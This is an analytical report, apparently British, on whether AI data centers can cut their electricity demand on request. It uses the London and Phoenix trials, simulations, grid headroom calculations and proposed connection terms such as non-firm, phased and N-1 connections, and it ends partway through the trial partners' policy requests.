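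The investigation of the 2019 power cut had more outside scrutiny than the London trial. ESO hired the engineering consultancy DNV GL to review its analysis, and MacIver and colleagues then compared their own model with separate measurements of the grid's frequency. They concluded that the early loss of small generators was probably at least 580 MW, higher than ESO's main estimate of 500 MW. A similar check of the trial would require the meter readings and a list of all 22 requests. When it announced the results, National Grid promised to share the performance data with industry, regulators and policymakers.

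## Would the same response hold in a full-size data center?

A 100 MW data center draws almost 800 times as much power as the London cluster, and Emerald AI has not yet published a test of Conductor near that size. Its earlier American tests used clusters about as small as London's. For larger sites, the evidence comes mainly from simulations and what engineers know about big data centers. A 96 MW site in Virginia should provide a direct test, but it is behind schedule.

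### Field tests in the United States

Emerald AI first tried Conductor in May 2025, at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Colangelo and colleagues used 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, an older model rated at about 400 watts each, or about 100 kW in total. Two local utilities required the cluster to lower its power to 25% below its average level when demand on their networks peaked. It had 15 minutes to reach that level, had to stay there for three hours, and then took another 15 minutes to recover. It did this on 1 May for one utility and on 3 May for the other. In a replay of a 2020 emergency in California, the cluster also cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

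The team ran 33 experiments in Phoenix, each lasting three to six hours, and reports that Conductor met the power and job-speed requirements in all of them. In one of the four job mixes, inference that Conductor was not allowed to slow down took up 14 of the 32 servers. If every server drew the same power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by about 44% to lower the total by 25%.

In the later test, Williams and colleagues moved 10% of the requests to a language model from Virginia to Chicago during a winter peak on the Virginia utility's network. Conductor had left this kind of job alone in Phoenix. The model was small enough for each copy to run on a single chip, so the team could take chips out of service one at a time. The largest models run across many chips, and an operator would have to take a whole group out of service at once.

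Google has agreed with utilities across the United States to reduce its demand by up to 1 GW when needed, according to Harder (2026), in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*. That is much more than any of these tests covered, and it is good evidence that a company that runs its own data centers will promise flexibility on a large scale. But the commitment is spread over many places, and a British planner would need to know how much one site reduced its demand when asked.

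### Have Aurora and Santa Clara run yet?

Aurora is a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, built by the developer Digital Realty for NVIDIA's chips and Emerald AI's software. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) describes Aurora as the software's first commercial rollout. The partners originally planned to open it in the first half of 2026, according to Latitude Media's *How the world's first flexible AI factory will work in tandem*. EPRI later scheduled its flexibility test there for late 2026. On 16 September, Emerald AI's chief executive wrote in *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) that the partners would turn the site on "later this year". By early December they had announced neither an opening nor a test result.

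Aurora will be a much better guide to large sites than the London trial. Data centers of this size usually fill up in stages, though, so the first results may come from only part of it. Aurora will also be an unusually favorable case, because the partners designed the building for flexibility and NVIDIA is setting up its own research center there.

The Santa Clara pilot with Silicon Valley Power, the city's electricity utility, would vary the power use of an NVIDIA data center to free up capacity on the local grid. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* announces the pilot but gives no size, start date or result. It lists five completed demonstrations, in Phoenix, Chicago, Virginia, Portland and London. By September, Sivaram counted six. The sixth could be Santa Clara, but the count alone doesn't show how the pilot performed.

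### What changes between 130 kW and 100 MW

In the earlier transformer example, a 100 MW data center had to be able to cut 20 MW. Assume that its computers draw 83 MW, and that cooling and other building equipment draw the remaining 17 MW.

When chips slow down, they give off less heat within seconds, but the coolant is still warm and the pumps and chillers take longer to slow down. At first, the computers have to provide the whole 20 MW reduction by cutting their power by 24%, which is within the range of the London and Phoenix tests. As the cooling catches up, the site's power falls further, and the software can let some jobs speed up again. To do this, it has to track the power use of the whole building, not just the racks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large sites will need coordinated control of computing, cooling and power equipment.

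Cooling can also supply part of the cut. Ji, Crozier and Liska (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers*, simulated a site with 400 chips that chills a tank of coolant before an hour when electricity is expensive, then lets it warm up. This saves 8 kW, about 4% of the site's power, but only briefly. On the model's figures, the tank can absorb about 155 kWh of heat before it gets too warm, and the servers produce that much in less than an hour.

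Tenants are a harder problem. In a colocation data center, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, while the tenants own the servers and decide what runs on them. The landlord can't cap a tenant's chips or pause its jobs unless the lease allows it. If tenants with half of the computing agree to take part, their computers have to cut the 20 MW from a load of about 42 MW. That 48% cut is deeper than any in London or Phoenix. Other tenants could also offset some of the reduction by starting new work during the event.

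A site that only runs live services would have to send requests elsewhere. If its power fell in proportion to its traffic, it would need to move about 24% of its requests, more than twice the share that moved from Virginia to Chicago. The real share would be higher because idle chips still draw some power. The operator would also need roughly 20 MW of spare computing capacity at other sites, with the same models already loaded.

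If each chip drew as much power as in London, 83 MW would run about 60,000 chips. Running many separate jobs on them could make a power target easier to hold, because the random ups and downs of independent jobs partly cancel out. With 100 times as many jobs, the fluctuations would be about a tenth as large relative to total power.

A single training run spread over tens of thousands of chips doesn't have this advantage. The chips work in step and have to wait for the slowest, so capping a few of them slows the whole run, and pausing the run removes its entire load almost at once. Unless the restart was gradual, the load would return just as abruptly. If the site took 15 minutes to recover from its 20 MW cut, as the Phoenix utilities required, its power would rise by about 1.3 MW a minute.

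Response time could also change. In Phoenix, Conductor was a central program that posted each new power cap to a shared store, which software on all 32 servers monitored. A 100 MW site would have thousands of servers. Coordinating them is an ordinary engineering problem, but only a measurement at that scale would show whether London's 40-second response time holds.

### Which types of data center can flex the most?

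The evidence for each type comes from different methods, so the percentages in this table are only a rough guide.

| Type | Who controls the jobs | Evidence so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training by one company | The company | Cuts of 25% in Phoenix and up to 40% in London, on small clusters with mixed jobs | Very large jobs slow down or stop as a whole |
| AI inference | The company running the service | 10% of requests moved to another city | Users are waiting, and the work needs spare chips elsewhere |
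| Cloud computing | The cloud company schedules jobs, but customers decide what can wait | Cuts of 2% to 6% in simulations that mainly reschedule jobs | Many customers with unpredictable work |
| Colocation | The tenants | About 4% for up to an hour from cooling alone, in a simulation | The landlord doesn't control the servers |

The London and Phoenix clusters belonged to cloud companies, but the researchers and their partners chose the jobs and decided which could be slowed. The clusters were therefore run more like those of a company scheduling its own work than those of a cloud provider serving paying customers.

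Su, Du and Wang (2026), in *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers*, used real customer behavior instead, taking one day of 2020 records from an Alibaba cluster with 7,828 jobs and about 540 kW of demand. They calculated how far the cluster's power could fall for 25 minutes if batch jobs started at different times. Keeping every job within its original waiting time would have cut demand by 10.8 kW, or 2%. Letting each job wait longer, by up to its own running time, would have cut it by 32.5 kW. The paper reports this as about 7%, although it is 6% of 540 kW. Live jobs contributed almost nothing because they started as soon as they arrived.

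Larger cuts also could not be held for as long. With a moderate limit on delays, the cluster could cut its power use by 10 kW for 340 minutes, but by 20 kW for only 120 minutes.

Ji and colleagues found a similar 5% cut when their simulated site faced a one-hour tripling of the electricity price. The average job waited 3.2 hours to start instead of 1.4. The size of the cut depended heavily on how busy the site was. In a version where the scheduler knew about future jobs, it could cut power by 19.6% with 100 jobs in the queue but by only 4.9% with 200. This is awkward for AI companies, which want to keep their expensive chips busy.

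Deeper cuts also cost much more. In the simulation, delaying jobs for longer became worthwhile mainly above $3,000 per megawatt-hour. The researchers assumed that each chip earned $2.30 an hour. Each chip and its share of the server drew 0.75 kW at full load, so a megawatt-hour of electricity earned about $3,000. The researchers expect companies that train their own models to flex at lower prices because they don't earn money from each job and can better predict what will run next.

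The gap between 5% and 40% comes mostly from what each study allowed. Neither simulation could cap a chip's power or pause a job once it had started. Conductor could do both, and the researchers had marked plenty of its jobs as flexible. A commercial cloud would probably fall between the two, depending on how many customers accepted slower jobs in return for a discount or earlier access to chips. A company training its own models could plausibly make the 20 MW cut, but a colocation landlord probably couldn't without its tenants' agreement.

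### How would a grid operator verify a cut?

A meter can measure how much power a data center used during an event, but not its baseline, which is how much it would have used otherwise. The size of the cut is the difference between the two.

A site might normally draw 80 MW at 6 p.m. but be drawing 90 MW when the request arrives because it has started a large job. If it then drops to 68 MW, it has cut 12 MW from its normal evening level but 22 MW from its level just before the event. If the operator had paid for a 20 MW cut, whether the site had delivered it would depend on which baseline was used.

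Some baselines are also easy to inflate. Ji and colleagues found that their scheduler moved work into the hours around the expensive one, and chilling the coolant in advance also uses extra power. A baseline measured just before an event would include that extra power and overstate the cut, even if nobody intended it. Ji and colleagues could avoid this problem by simulating the same hour with and without the price rise, but a grid operator can't observe the same hour both ways. Colangelo and colleagues used the cluster's average power as the baseline in Phoenix. EPRI has since estimated that the London cluster cut its emissions by more than 10% while following the carbon signal, a figure that also depends on a baseline.

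A local network limit is simpler to check because it doesn't require a baseline. In the transformer example, the network is safe if the data center stays below 80 MW, whatever it would otherwise have drawn. The operator can set that limit in advance and check it with a meter. A flexibility service pays for a change in demand, so it has to estimate what the data center would otherwise have drawn.

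The operator also needs a meter at the grid connection that the data center company can't adjust. The Phoenix team measured power at the chips, while Williams and colleagues took chip readings every five seconds in Virginia and Chicago and checked them against Oracle's rack data for each minute. Those readings are useful for controlling jobs and could help explain why a site had missed its target, but they leave out the cooling and any tenants who didn't take part.

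Verification also requires the two sides to agree beforehand on what the site has promised. EPRI's Flex MOSAIC classes are meant to give them a common way to describe it, because a promise to cut 20 MW can mean very different things. On cold evenings, the network might need the cut for three hours, ten times a winter, with a day's notice. The Phoenix trial came close to testing this kind of cut. After a transformer failure, the network might need the cut within minutes and then again in every busy hour until engineers had repaired the transformer, which could take months. The London trial tested whether a site could respond that quickly, but its five days were too few to test whether customers would tolerate repeated cuts for months.

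A Flex MOSAIC class describes what a site should be able to do, but someone still has to test whether it can. More than 50 organizations have signed an open letter supporting the framework, according to EPRI. They include NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and two American grid operators, MISO and SPP. The letter doesn't oblige them to use the classes in their connection rules. EPRI was still collecting feedback when it reported this and planned to finish its reference design and tools for adopting the framework by the end of 2026. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that in June, data centers and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines.

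The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched on 16 September 2026, wants to help write such rules. It is a relaunch of a largely inactive industry group from 2014. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists 18 launch partners, including National Grid, the AI company Anthropic and the power producer RWE. The alliance wants regulators to judge data centers by measured performance, whether they cut grid demand with software, batteries or generators. According to Parker, it also wants each site's obligations defined before the site connects, along with standard performance metrics and data sharing.

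These are sensible demands, and Harder quotes Sivaram as saying that only "verifiable and enforceable" flexibility should earn a faster or larger connection. But several members would profit from lenient tests, since NVIDIA, National Grid and, according to Dina, RWE have invested in Emerald AI. Grid operators would therefore do better to set the pass mark themselves and use readings from their own meters. The alliance is campaigning mainly in the United States, where Sivaram says it will make its case in state capitals and Washington.

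## How much more demand could the grid connect if data centers cut their power on request?

At a nearly full substation, a data center that can reliably cut its power by 40% could be two-thirds larger than one that can't cut at all. The gain is smaller or zero at other bottlenecks, because a cut only helps if it happens in the right place and lasts as long as the shortage.

| What the grid is short of | How long the shortage lasts | What a cut does |
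|---|---|---|
| Capacity at a local substation | A few hours on the busiest days, or every busy hour until repairs finish after a failure | Makes room for a larger site |
| Capacity on a transmission boundary | Hours to days, often depending on the wind | Helps or does harm, depending on which side of the boundary the site is on |
| Generation on a windless winter evening | Often more than four hours | Helps from almost anywhere, if it lasts long enough |
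| A line or substation not yet built | Every hour until construction ends | Nothing, unless the site can already reach the grid another way |

### A full substation

The largest site the grid can connect depends on the grid's headroom at the busiest hour, H, and the fraction of its power that the site can dependably cut, f. A site with a full power of D draws D × (1 − f) during a cut. This must not exceed H, so the largest site has a full power of H/(1 − f).

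As an illustration, suppose a substation has 40 MW of headroom:

| Dependable cut | Largest site |
|---|---|
| None | 40 MW |
| 10% | 44 MW |
| 25% | 53 MW |
| 40% | 67 MW |
| 60% | 100 MW |

A 100 MW site would therefore need a 60% cut, deeper than any in the London trial. In the earlier transformer example, a site of the same size needed only a 20% cut because the headroom was 80 MW.

Deeper cuts let the grid connect disproportionately more demand, but a site that cuts less than planned could exceed the available headroom. If the 67 MW site cut its power by only 30% when asked, it would draw 47 MW, which is 7 MW more than the headroom. Planners would have to use a cut they could count on every time, rather than the best result from a trial.

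On-site batteries could modestly cut the power data centers draw from the grid without slowing any computers. Researchers at WU Vienna studied 96 data centers connected to UK Power Networks, which runs the local networks in and around London. They found that batteries could lower the sites' peak draw by 10% to 15%, according to Data Centre Review's *On-site batteries could ease data centre strain on the grid*. With a cut of that size, a site of 44 to 47 MW could connect where the grid has 40 MW of headroom.

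The amount of computing lost can be small. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the site has to cut its power by an average of 20% for 200 hours a year. That is equivalent to 40 hours at full power out of 8,760, or about 0.5% of its annual energy. The site would lose less computing if it could catch up on some of the work later. But it would still need to cut its power by the full 40% in the worst hour to justify a 67 MW connection.

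A larger site would face more constrained hours, since it would exceed the headroom on milder days too. The number of constrained hours also depends on how cautious the grid operator is. The operator could keep the site within the limit in every busy hour, in case a transformer fails. Or it could let the site run at full power and require a cut only after a failure, which might mean no cuts in most years. The site would then have to cut its power before the remaining transformers overheated. The London trial's response times of 30 to 70 seconds would probably be fast enough, since transformers can usually carry a moderate overload for several minutes.

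The cuts also have to come when local demand peaks, which may not be when national prices are high. In *Can battery deployment avoid network reinforcement in an unbundled electricity system*, Brush (2025) found that batteries trading on the British wholesale market could raise peak demand on local networks with no solar generation. Brush concluded that batteries can't replace reinforcement under current arrangements. A data center that moved its work to the cheapest hours could also raise the local peak.

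### A congested transmission boundary

A transmission boundary is a line planners draw across the map to measure how much power can flow from one part of the country to another. On windy days, Scottish wind farms can generate more power than the lines to England can carry. NESO then has to turn down wind farms north of the boundary and turn up gas plants south of it.

If a data center in London cuts its power at such a time, the gas plants can burn less fuel. But the cut doesn't let any more wind power through, because the lines from Scotland are still full. A data center in Scotland that cut its power would leave even more wind power unused. It could help by running more jobs while the wind was strong.

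Britain turned down 8.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of wind generation in 2024, according to minutes of the AI Energy Council (2026), where ministers meet energy and technology companies. That is about 40% of the electricity NESO expects all British data centers to use in 2030. But a data center can't run on surplus wind alone, because it also needs power on calm days. NESO recommends sites near low-carbon generation and spare network capacity in parts of Scotland, as long as the system remains secure when the wind drops.

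For this constraint, location matters more than the ability to cut power on request. *Implications of rapid data centre growth on the British power system* (Jamieson, Skellern and colleagues, 2026) divided Great Britain into 14 zones and compared the effects of putting different amounts of data center demand in different places. Adding more data centers increased gas generation and emissions. Moving some of them from the south to Scotland limited the increase, wasted less wind power and reduced the strain on one of the country's most important grid boundaries. But NESO expects that at most 20% of future data center demand could go to Scotland, even with strong incentives, because many data centers need to be near their users or good telecoms links.

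A cut in the south would help more when the lines into a region couldn't carry enough power to meet its demand, for example because one was out of service. The H/(1 − f) formula would then apply to the region's headroom, which all the new sites there would share.

### A windless winter evening

When the whole country is short of generation, a cut in data center power use helps almost anywhere, but it has to last. *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much data centers could help Great Britain in 2035, using 15 years of past weather and simulated random failures of power plants.

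The measure, capacity credit, is the extra demand that a cut allows the grid to supply, as a percentage of the cut. If data centers offer a 100 MW cut and the grid can then serve 25 MW more ordinary demand without increasing the expected shortfall, the capacity credit is 25%.

The data centers in the model draw 4.2 GW on average. Ren and colleagues assumed that 30% of this demand takes part and that those sites can postpone a fifth of their computing. Because idle computers still use power, this gives a maximum cut of 113 MW. The researchers then compared several ways of providing it:

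| How the data centers provide the cut | Capacity credit |
|---|---|
| Postpone work by up to 8 hours | 25% |
| Postpone work by up to 4 hours | 14% |
| Cut from 4 to 8 p.m. every winter weekday | 7% |
| Dedicated batteries that last 8 hours | 23% |
| Dedicated batteries that last 2 hours | 6% |
| Backup batteries that hold 10 minutes of power and keep 5 in reserve | 3% |

Even the best option lets the grid supply only 29 MW of extra demand. More than four-fifths of the expected shortfall comes in shortages longer than four hours, so postponed work can come due while power is still scarce. The fixed evening cut postpones over 20 times as much work as the eight-hour option but provides less than a third of the benefit, because most winter evenings have enough power. A contract for cuts only during real shortages would help the grid more and disrupt data centers less.

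These low credits depend on the requirement to finish all postponed work within four or eight hours. The London cluster held a 10% cut for more than ten hours, and a data center that could wait days to catch up would be worth more to the grid. If a cut lasted through every shortage and the postponed work resumed only afterward, it would earn a credit close to 100%. The model also leaves out network limits, so it can't show whether a particular site could connect.

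### A line or substation that has not been built

A site with no line to the grid has no headroom, so H/(1 − f) is zero no matter how large a cut the site offers, unless it can run entirely without the grid. Energy Systems Catapult's *Data centres as energy flexibility assets* reports connection delays of up to 14 years in some areas.

A large site needs its own cables and a substation bay, and the wider network may also need reinforcement so that it can supply the site at the busiest hour, even after a fault. A flexible site still needs the cables and bay, but it may be able to connect before the reinforcement is ready. NESO likewise describes non-firm connections as a temporary arrangement until the transmission owner has built out the network.

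The time saved is the gap between the completion dates of the local substation and the wider reinforcement. If, for example, the substation will be ready in 2029 and the reinforcement in 2033, a flexible data center could start four years earlier. If the substation is finished last, flexibility saves no time. A developer would also need to know for how many hours it would have to cut its power before the reinforcement is finished, and NESO's evidence to Parliament gives no estimate.

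### Could 6 GW of data centers give back 2 GW?

In its press release on the London results, National Grid said that Britain was preparing for over 6 GW of data centers by 2030 and that the technology could enable them to "add more than 2 GW of capacity back to the grid". It didn't explain the 2 GW figure, which does not appear in the technical report. The figure implies a cut of about a third, and may be based on the London cluster, which National Grid said cut its demand by "more than a third in under a minute".

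Cutting data centers' power on request would not create new grid capacity. If 6 GW of new data centers cut their demand by 2 GW, the grid would still have to supply 4 GW more than it did before they connected.

A one-third cut also yields 2 GW only if data centers are using all 6 GW at the time, and they rarely use all the power they are entitled to. In its evidence to Parliament, NESO forecast 5.2 GW of connected data centers in 2030, using just over 20 TWh a year. That is an average of 2.3 GW, or about 44% of capacity. Usage is low partly because data centers take about seven years on average to reach their eventual demand, so those that connect late in the decade will still be below that level in 2030.

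AI training sites run closer to full power than inference or colocation sites. REA's *The grid's new best friend* quotes a consultancy report that puts average use at over 80% for training, about 40% for inference and 20% to 35% for colocation. The table applies some of these figures to 6 GW of capacity.

| How much of the 6 GW is in use | Power in use | Result of a one-third cut | Cut needed to reach 2 GW |
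|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.0 GW | 2.0 GW | 33% |
| 80%, as at AI training sites | 4.8 GW | 1.6 GW | 42% |
| 44%, as in NESO's forecast | 2.6 GW | 0.9 GW | 76% |

Even if every site trained AI models, the cut needed would be slightly deeper than the deepest one in London. The real mix will be less favorable, because Britain already has 2.4 GW of data centers that mainly run traditional services such as banking, according to *Operability Challenges with Large Data Centre Load*, a presentation by NESO engineer Zhou. If these count toward the 6 GW and can't cut their power, the other 3.6 GW would have to cut by 56%, even when running at full power.

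Estimates of how much data centers can flex vary widely. Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* estimates that only 3% of global capacity could shift its power demand, and finds more potential in on-site generation and storage. Three percent of 6 GW is 180 MW. REA, a renewable energy trade body that wants faster connections for flexible sites, says modern data centers can readily flex about half their load. On that basis, it expects British data centers to provide 1.6 to 3.3 GW of flexibility by 2035, five years after National Grid's date.

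Better measurements would narrow the range. Imperial College London's *Workshop Summary* reports that experts at the university's workshop identified the lack of good public data on how British data centers use power as a fundamental obstacle to planning.

Two gigawatts is about 50,000 times the 39 kW that the London cluster saved in its emergency test. A reduction that large would have to come from many sites with different owners, customers and software, and those sites would have to coordinate their return to normal. If all 2 GW came back within seconds, the sudden rise in demand would be larger than the loss of generation at the start of the 2019 emergency.

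Cutting the 2.6 GW in the table's last row by 10% to 33% would reduce demand by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 GW. That is a more plausible range for 2030, though reaching 0.9 GW would still require every site to take part. Even if data centers offered a 2 GW cut during a long national shortage, the 25% capacity credit for postponing work by up to eight hours means the grid could connect only about 0.5 GW of additional demand. The amount would probably be lower, because the credit in the model falls slightly as more data centers take part.

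### Does Britain need the cuts to reach 6 GW?

At the AI Energy Council's April 2026 meeting, NESO said that 6 GW of data centers was broadly in line with its planning for 2030 and "manageable", but that exceeding it would need more work. The minutes don't record whether NESO was counting on any flexibility. The council also asked the Centre for Net Zero, a research group set up by Octopus Energy, to share a forthcoming paper on flexibility options for delivering 6 GW, so it evidently saw a possible use for flexibility even at that level. Demand that is manageable nationally can also be too much for a particular substation.

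The government's estimate may also imply more data center capacity than NESO forecast. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centers by 2030. If most of the existing 2.4 GW continues to serve traditional customers, the total could exceed 8 GW, compared with NESO's 2030 forecast of 3.7 to 6.3 GW for all data centers.

The H/(1 − f) formula gives a rough estimate of the cut needed to close that gap. Suppose 6 GW were a hard limit at the winter peak, which NESO did not claim. If 8.4 GW of data centers were running at full power, they would have to reliably cut their demand by about 29% to fit. If they were using only 70% of their capacity, they would draw 5.9 GW and fit without any cut. The share of their capacity that data centers use could therefore matter as much as their flexibility.

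### What can Britain learn from American headroom studies?

The best-known estimates of how much demand a grid could add through flexibility come from the United States. Norris and colleagues calculated that the 22 largest American grid areas could take 76 to 126 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% to 1% of their annual energy. The AI Energy Management Alliance uses a similar figure, about 100 GW, in its campaign for faster connections.

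Such small percentages can still require very deep cuts in power. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) notes that 0.25% of annual energy could mean a 12.5% cut for 175 hours, which might barely affect a training cluster, or a complete shutdown for 22 hours. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, one of the partners in the London trial.

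They modeled 16 American regions with power plants and storage fixed at 2024 levels, and placed the new demand wherever it would need the fewest cuts:

| New demand | Average hours of cuts per year | Average deepest cut | Longest single cut in any region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 2 | 53% | 3 hours |
| 50 GW | 16 | 79% | 8 hours |
| 100 GW | 146 | 97% | 43 hours |

At 50 GW, the new sites lost less than 0.1% of their annual energy, but in 14 of the 16 regions they had to cut their power by more than 90% in at least one hour, far more than the 40% reached in London. This is partly because the required cut is 1 − H/D, so where there is almost no headroom at the peak, the cut is close to 100% even for a fairly small amount of new demand.

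Location made a large difference in this study too. When the researchers placed 49 GW of new data centers where developers had announced them, those in the region that includes Virginia had to cut their power for more than 550 hours a year.

Johnson and colleagues regard their results as upper limits, and in practice their model can reach a national total of about half the alliance's 100 GW. Supplying more demand from existing plants also meant burning more coal and gas, because flexibility can reduce demand in the worst hours but the data centers still need power for the rest of the year.

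These totals can't be scaled down to give a British figure. In the model, 50 GW is about 4% of America's generating capacity, while 6 GW is 13% of Britain's peak demand. Many American regions are most strained on hot summer afternoons, when solar power can help. British demand peaks on dark winter evenings, and because Britain increasingly depends on wind, a shortage can last longer than an evening. The American model also leaves out bottlenecks within each region, such as full substations, which often delay British data centers. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) compares the PJM grid in the eastern United States with South Korea's and also finds that the value of flexibility depends on the grid.

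## On what terms could a flexible data center connect?

A data center can accept weaker rights to power in return for an earlier connection, or it can sell reductions in its power use to the grid as a service. In Britain today, a site that accepts weaker rights usually isn't paid for the reductions, and selling them as a service doesn't by itself get a site connected earlier.

The table uses definitions from the report by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius on the London trial, and options from Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026).

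| Option | When the site may have to cut | Deepest cut | Payment | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-firm connection | During faults, outages or heavy loading | 100% | Usually none | Yes |
| Part firm, part non-firm | The same | The non-firm share | Usually none | Yes on local networks, by negotiation elsewhere |
| Phased connection | Never, within the power agreed so far | None | None | Yes |
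| "N-1 connection" | Probably after equipment fails | Undecided | Undecided | No, a proposal |
| Flexibility service | When the buyer calls on it | Whatever the site has sold | Yes | Yes |
| Operational control measure | When the whole system is under stress | Undecided | Undecided | No, a proposal |

### Non-firm connections

A non-firm customer can usually connect sooner because the network owner doesn't have to finish all the reinforcement first. In exchange, the grid operator can cut the customer's power by up to 100%. The partners' definition includes no minimum notice for these cuts and no limit on the number of hours they can last.

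These terms go well beyond what the trial showed. The deepest cut in the London trial was 40%, which would leave a 100 MW site still drawing 60 MW. Under a fully non-firm connection, the operator could require that site to draw nothing. A site with enough generators to cover its whole demand could accept a non-firm connection without software like Conductor.

Many developers told Ofgem that they would consider non-firm or phased connections to connect earlier, while other respondents said these were already available on request. Developers have since told Ofgem that early discussions with network operators don't always happen, so applicants may not know what they can ask for. Network operators said they were reluctant to discuss tailored terms because they had so many enquiries and feared that special treatment would look discriminatory. Ofgem thinks the rules already allow operators to adapt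 an offer to a customer's needs.

### A site with 60 MW firm and 40 MW non-firm

Suppose a 100 MW data center agrees to 60 MW of firm power and 40 MW of non-firm power. On most days it can draw the full 100 MW. When the network is short of capacity, the grid operator can order it to cut its draw to 60 MW, but no lower, so the network needs only 60 MW of spare capacity for it at the busiest hour.

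Going from 100 MW to 60 MW is a 40% cut, which matches the deepest cut in the London trial. The cluster there made it in about a minute. If the site were drawing 80 MW when the instruction came, a 25% cut would be enough.

But this leaves no margin for error, and the London figure covers only the racks of computers. If this site's computers draw 83 MW and its cooling takes time to slow down, as in the earlier example, the computers would initially have to cut their power by 48%. With 70 MW firm and 30 MW non-firm, the initial cut would be a more manageable 36%, but the site would need another 10 MW of headroom.

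How long a data center must reduce its power use is a bigger problem than how much. Suppose a transformer fails and takes five days to repair. If the network is short of capacity only from 4 to 8 p.m. each day, the data center would have to make five four-hour cuts. The London tests included cuts of that length, but the partners don't specify how long the cluster held a 40% cut.

If the network is short of capacity day and night, the cut lasts the full five days, or 120 hours, and the site uses 4,800 MWh less than it would at full power. A battery that could supply 40 MW for four hours would cover a thirtieth of that. The one long cut that the partners describe in detail lasted just over ten hours and was a quarter as deep.

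The site also couldn't easily catch up afterward, because a data center that runs near its limit has few spare chips. Ji and colleagues assumed in their simulation that computing earned about $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the site could lose up to $14 million of work, usually without compensation. It would probably want generators for rare long repairs, even if software could handle ordinary winter peaks.

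### Phased connections

A phased connection limits how much power the site can use at first, but the operator doesn't normally cut the site's supply below the amount agreed so far. A 100 MW site might get 30 MW in 2029, 60 MW in 2031 and the full 100 MW in 2034, as the network owner completes each part of the reinforcement.

A phased connection suits data centers, which usually take years to fill with servers. Developers who answered NESO's survey were particularly interested in phased connections if they brought earlier connection dates. A developer doesn't need flexible computing to use one, but it needs confidence that each phase will arrive on time, since a tenant may already have ordered servers for the next phase.

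Ofgem is considering requiring data centers to disclose how quickly they expect their demand to grow and how much of their capacity they expect to use. Planners could then rely less on guesswork when they study the data centers' effect on the network.

A developer could also combine the two approaches. The site with 60 MW of firm power could use its other 40 MW on non-firm terms from the start, and each completed upgrade could make part of that 40 MW firm.

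### The proposed "N-1 connection"

Data center developers and their advisers have suggested an "N-1 connection", a new type of non-firm connection named after the planning rule. It would depart from the Security and Quality of Supply Standard. Ofgem is studying the risks with network operators and has not published detailed terms. The name suggests that a site would use the capacity planners normally hold in reserve and give it up if a component failed.

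In the earlier transformer example, the headroom is only 80 MW because planners count the capacity of only two of the three transformers. When all three are working, 320 MW of capacity is unused even at the 400 MW winter peak.

A 300 MW data center could therefore run at full power until a transformer failed. If that happened at the busiest hour, the other two would carry 700 MW, 46% more than their combined rating. The data center would have to cut its power use by 73%, to 80 MW, before the transformers overheated. The network owner would probably want equipment that could disconnect the data center automatically.

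The London results support a much smaller site. A data center of up to 133 MW could reduce its demand to 80 MW with a 40% cut. If a transformer failed at the busiest hour, the overload would be about 11%, which would leave more time to respond.

An N-1 connection might bring fewer cuts than an ordinary non-firm one, because a busy evening alone would not trigger a cut.

### Paid flexibility services

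With a flexibility service, the data center decides how much to offer and when, and the buyer pays for it. NESO buys services for the national system, such as Quick Reserve, and local network companies buy services to relieve their own lines and substations.

The local flexibility market is active but small. National Grid's local network company, NGED, called on 6.5 gigawatt-hours of flexibility in more than 110,000 events in 2025–26, according to National Grid's *NGED Distribution Flexibility Services Procurement Report 2025 26*. The average event was about 59 kWh, roughly what the London cluster would save by holding its 39 kW emergency cut for an hour and a half. A data center that cut its demand by 40 MW would match NGED's total for the year in about 163 hours.

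NGED mainly buys flexibility to put off reinforcement, but it has also started paying customers to use more electricity when renewable output is high. A summer trial delivered 498 MWh of extra demand, and the company now wants this service in 23 zones that cover more than half of its network. A data center could provide the service only if it had computing jobs waiting and idle chips to run them.

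A site normally can't be paid for a cut it already has to make. Under the partners' definition, a non-firm customer can sell flexibility only while the operator isn't curtailing it for another reason. Once the operator had ordered the example site down to 60 MW, the site would have to go below 60 MW to provide a paid service, and the London trial did not test a cut that deep.

### Mandatory curtailment as a backstop

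Ofgem is also considering an operational control measure, such as mandatory curtailment, for times when the whole system is under stress. It could write the measure into connection agreements or the Grid Code, the technical rules for users of the transmission network. If it chose the Grid Code, the measure might apply even to data centers with firm connections.

The argument for a backstop is that planners are cautious because they can't be sure how much power data centers will use or how much generation Britain will have. If NESO knew it could cut power to data centers in an emergency, it could make less cautious assumptions and let more of them connect. Ofgem expects to rely on the backstop less if more data centers volunteer for flexible connections or paid services.

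Ofgem's June update doesn't specify the depth of curtailment, the notice given or the payment for it. Ofgem also warns that studies will produce a range for how often curtailment might happen, not a fixed number and length of events. That makes the risk hard to price. The law firm HSF Kramer expects that mandatory curtailment could mean data centers need more on-site backup power.

The London results would be most useful here if the measure required only a partial cut. A 30% cut within a minute or so is close to what the cluster did in the surprise tests. If the measure required sites to disconnect completely, they would again depend on their generators.

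### What the trial partners want to change

Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius make three requests.

They want data centers to be able to choose non-firm access, under which the grid operator could cut their power during "specific constraint windows". That sounds narrower than their definition of non-firm, but they don't propose a maximum depth or number of hours for the cuts. Those limits would determine whether software alone could meet the terms.

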